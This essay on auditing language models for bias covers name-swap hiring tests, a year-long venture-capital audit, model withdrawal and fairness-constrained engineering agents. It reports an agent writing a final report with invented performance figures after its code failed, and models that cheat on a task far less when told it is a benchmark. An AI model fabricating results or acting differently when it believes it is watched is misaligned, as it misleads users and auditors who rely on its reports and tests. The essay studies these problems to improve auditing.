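When a company gives a language model a single job, auditors can test it in some of the ways they would test a model built for one task. If the job is screening applicants, they can borrow a method from research on human employers and submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

Gao and colleagues did this with 14 language models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real job advertisements and answered only yes or no. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced candidates with distinctively White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for testing 14 models. The reversal across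 generations is less certain than it may seem, because only one of the models was from 2023.

The four-fifths rule would not flag gaps this small. If a model advanced 50% of one group and 47% of another, the impact ratio would be 0.94, above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

The result of a bias test applies only to the task tested. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports no measurable bias when open-weight models, which anyone can download, assessed patients' pain. The paper calls this "a statement about a task, not about the models", because other researchers have found bias when models from the same families screened job applicants or sorted patients by urgency.

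It also applies to only one date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) asked language models to play a venture capital investor. Each model read a startup's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university, and in the name and pronouns, which signalled sex and origin. For each pitch, a model judged 216 versions of the founder 25 times each, making 5,400 decisions. Facchini tested four models in September 2025, six a year later, and six again in October 2026, when each model judged six pitches. The three rounds produced 248,400 decisions over 13 months.

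In all 16 runs of the original pitch, founders from elite universities such as Harvard got more money than founders from less prestigious ones. Facchini doesn't call this unfair, because education isn't a protected attribute and might be a legitimate consideration. The study tested whether a measurement from 2025 still described the models in 2026.

Only one of the four original models, a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name. Given the same prompts, its average premium for elite founders had fallen from €16,950 to €12,966, and a premium for French names over White American ones had disappeared. A joint test of all nine effects that Facchini measured shows that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005). But the profiles used only 36 names, so the 5,400 decisions carry less information than 5,400 independent ones would. When Facchini treated the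 name as the unit of analysis and corrected for nine comparisons, no single change was significant. The evidence for an overall change is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular change. Facchini's 2025 records don't include the version name that OpenAI's servers returned, so the comparison relies on the code that sent the requests to identify the version used.

The four companies also offered newer models. The table gives the average extra amount for elite founders, with the gap in standard deviations in brackets.

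| Company | Original model, September 2025 | Successor, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €16,950 (0.47) | €24,987 (0.34) |
| Google | €32,141 (0.42) | €21,051 (0.41) |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 (0.24) | €75,055 (0.77) |
| Mistral | €24,084 (0.23) | €19,691 (0.51) |

For OpenAI and Mistral, the two measures give conflicting results on whether the premium grew, because the spread of the amounts also changed. Only DeepSeek's change in the premium remains significant after the strictest correction. Its original model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor 33 points more often. Among funded founders, however, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only those amounts would have concluded that the preference had weakened.

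Facchini infers that a whole class of models can share a bias, but that evidence about its size applies only to the model tested and becomes obsolete when that model does. The results on elite universities fit this pattern. The hiring results of Gao and colleagues don't, because even the direction of the bias changed between models. A company therefore can't assume that a new model has the same bias as the one it replaces.

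The companies that supply the models control when an audit expires. Their stated notice periods for withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months, and in both cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice, the company gave three months instead of six. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for one model to its successor and disclosed this in its online changelog. New York City, by contrast, accepts a hiring audit for a year. It is often impossible even to request a fixed version of a model. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) tested 41 language models from eight developers on mental health advice, and only five of the models offered a dated version.

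Facchini proposes that every response include the model version that produced it, and that any change of model require a new audit. Both would help, and the version record would be easy to add. An employer can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the model stays the same until the employer replaces it. That would restore much of the reproducibility that Wang and colleagues associate with narrow models, but the employer would have to maintain the system.

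### When AI agents build the narrow model

General-purpose models can also write the code that trains a narrow one. A doctor could describe a task in plain language and get a finished classifier without making or even seeing the choices behind it. In *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026) tested whether such models follow a request to make the classifier fair.

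Researchers gave two AI agents, AIDE and Amazon's MLZero, more than 17,000 skin images labelled by skin tone, and asked for a model that separates malignant from benign lesions. They wrote four versions of the instructions. The first didn't mention fairness, the second asked the agent to be fair across skin tones, the third also asked for the smallest possible gap in AUC between light and dark skin without harming overall performance, and the fourth also suggested methods. Each agent worked from each version seven times. The researchers tested the resulting models on 656 images from a separate collection.

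The agents' models were less accurate and less fair than models built by human experts, and their quality varied more from run to run. They all scored at least 10 points of AUC below a panel of dermatologists. When the instructions mentioned only fairness, AIDE's code never used the skin-tone labels. When the instructions specified the gap in AUC, three of AIDE's seven programs included steps to reduce it, and when methods were suggested, all seven did.

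AIDE's programs often gave more weight to images of under-represented skin tones, but the models were still no fairer, and the AUC for the darkest skin was often close to 0.5. In some runs, a bug stopped all the code from working, but AIDE still wrote a final report with invented performance figures.

The study covers one task, and both agents relied on OpenAI models from the spring of 2025, which are far weaker than those available in late 2026. The study is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a current agent's classifier would be. The invented figures are a more lasting reason for caution, because a doctor who can't read the code can rely only on the report. Someone other than the agent needs to run the finished model on cases the agent never had access to.

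### Models that can recognise a test

A fixed predictor can't detect a test, so if the test cases resemble real ones, the tester doesn't have to wonder whether the model would behave differently in use.

Recent general-purpose models don't offer that assurance. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make such systems possible to oversee are weakening. Some recent models produce statements that they may be in a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the commentator cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audit transcripts, signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that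 Anthropic doesn't report how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the audit.

A contrastive test can measure the effect directly. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

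Audits of hiring could have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues took their names from the lists used in two well-known experiments on discrimination, which are probably in language models' training data. Their results don't show that any model recognised the experiment, but a model that did could treat those names more evenly than the names of real applicants. An employer could check by replacing the names on genuine applications with less familiar ones that signal the same groups, then comparing the gap between groups with the gap found using the standard lists.
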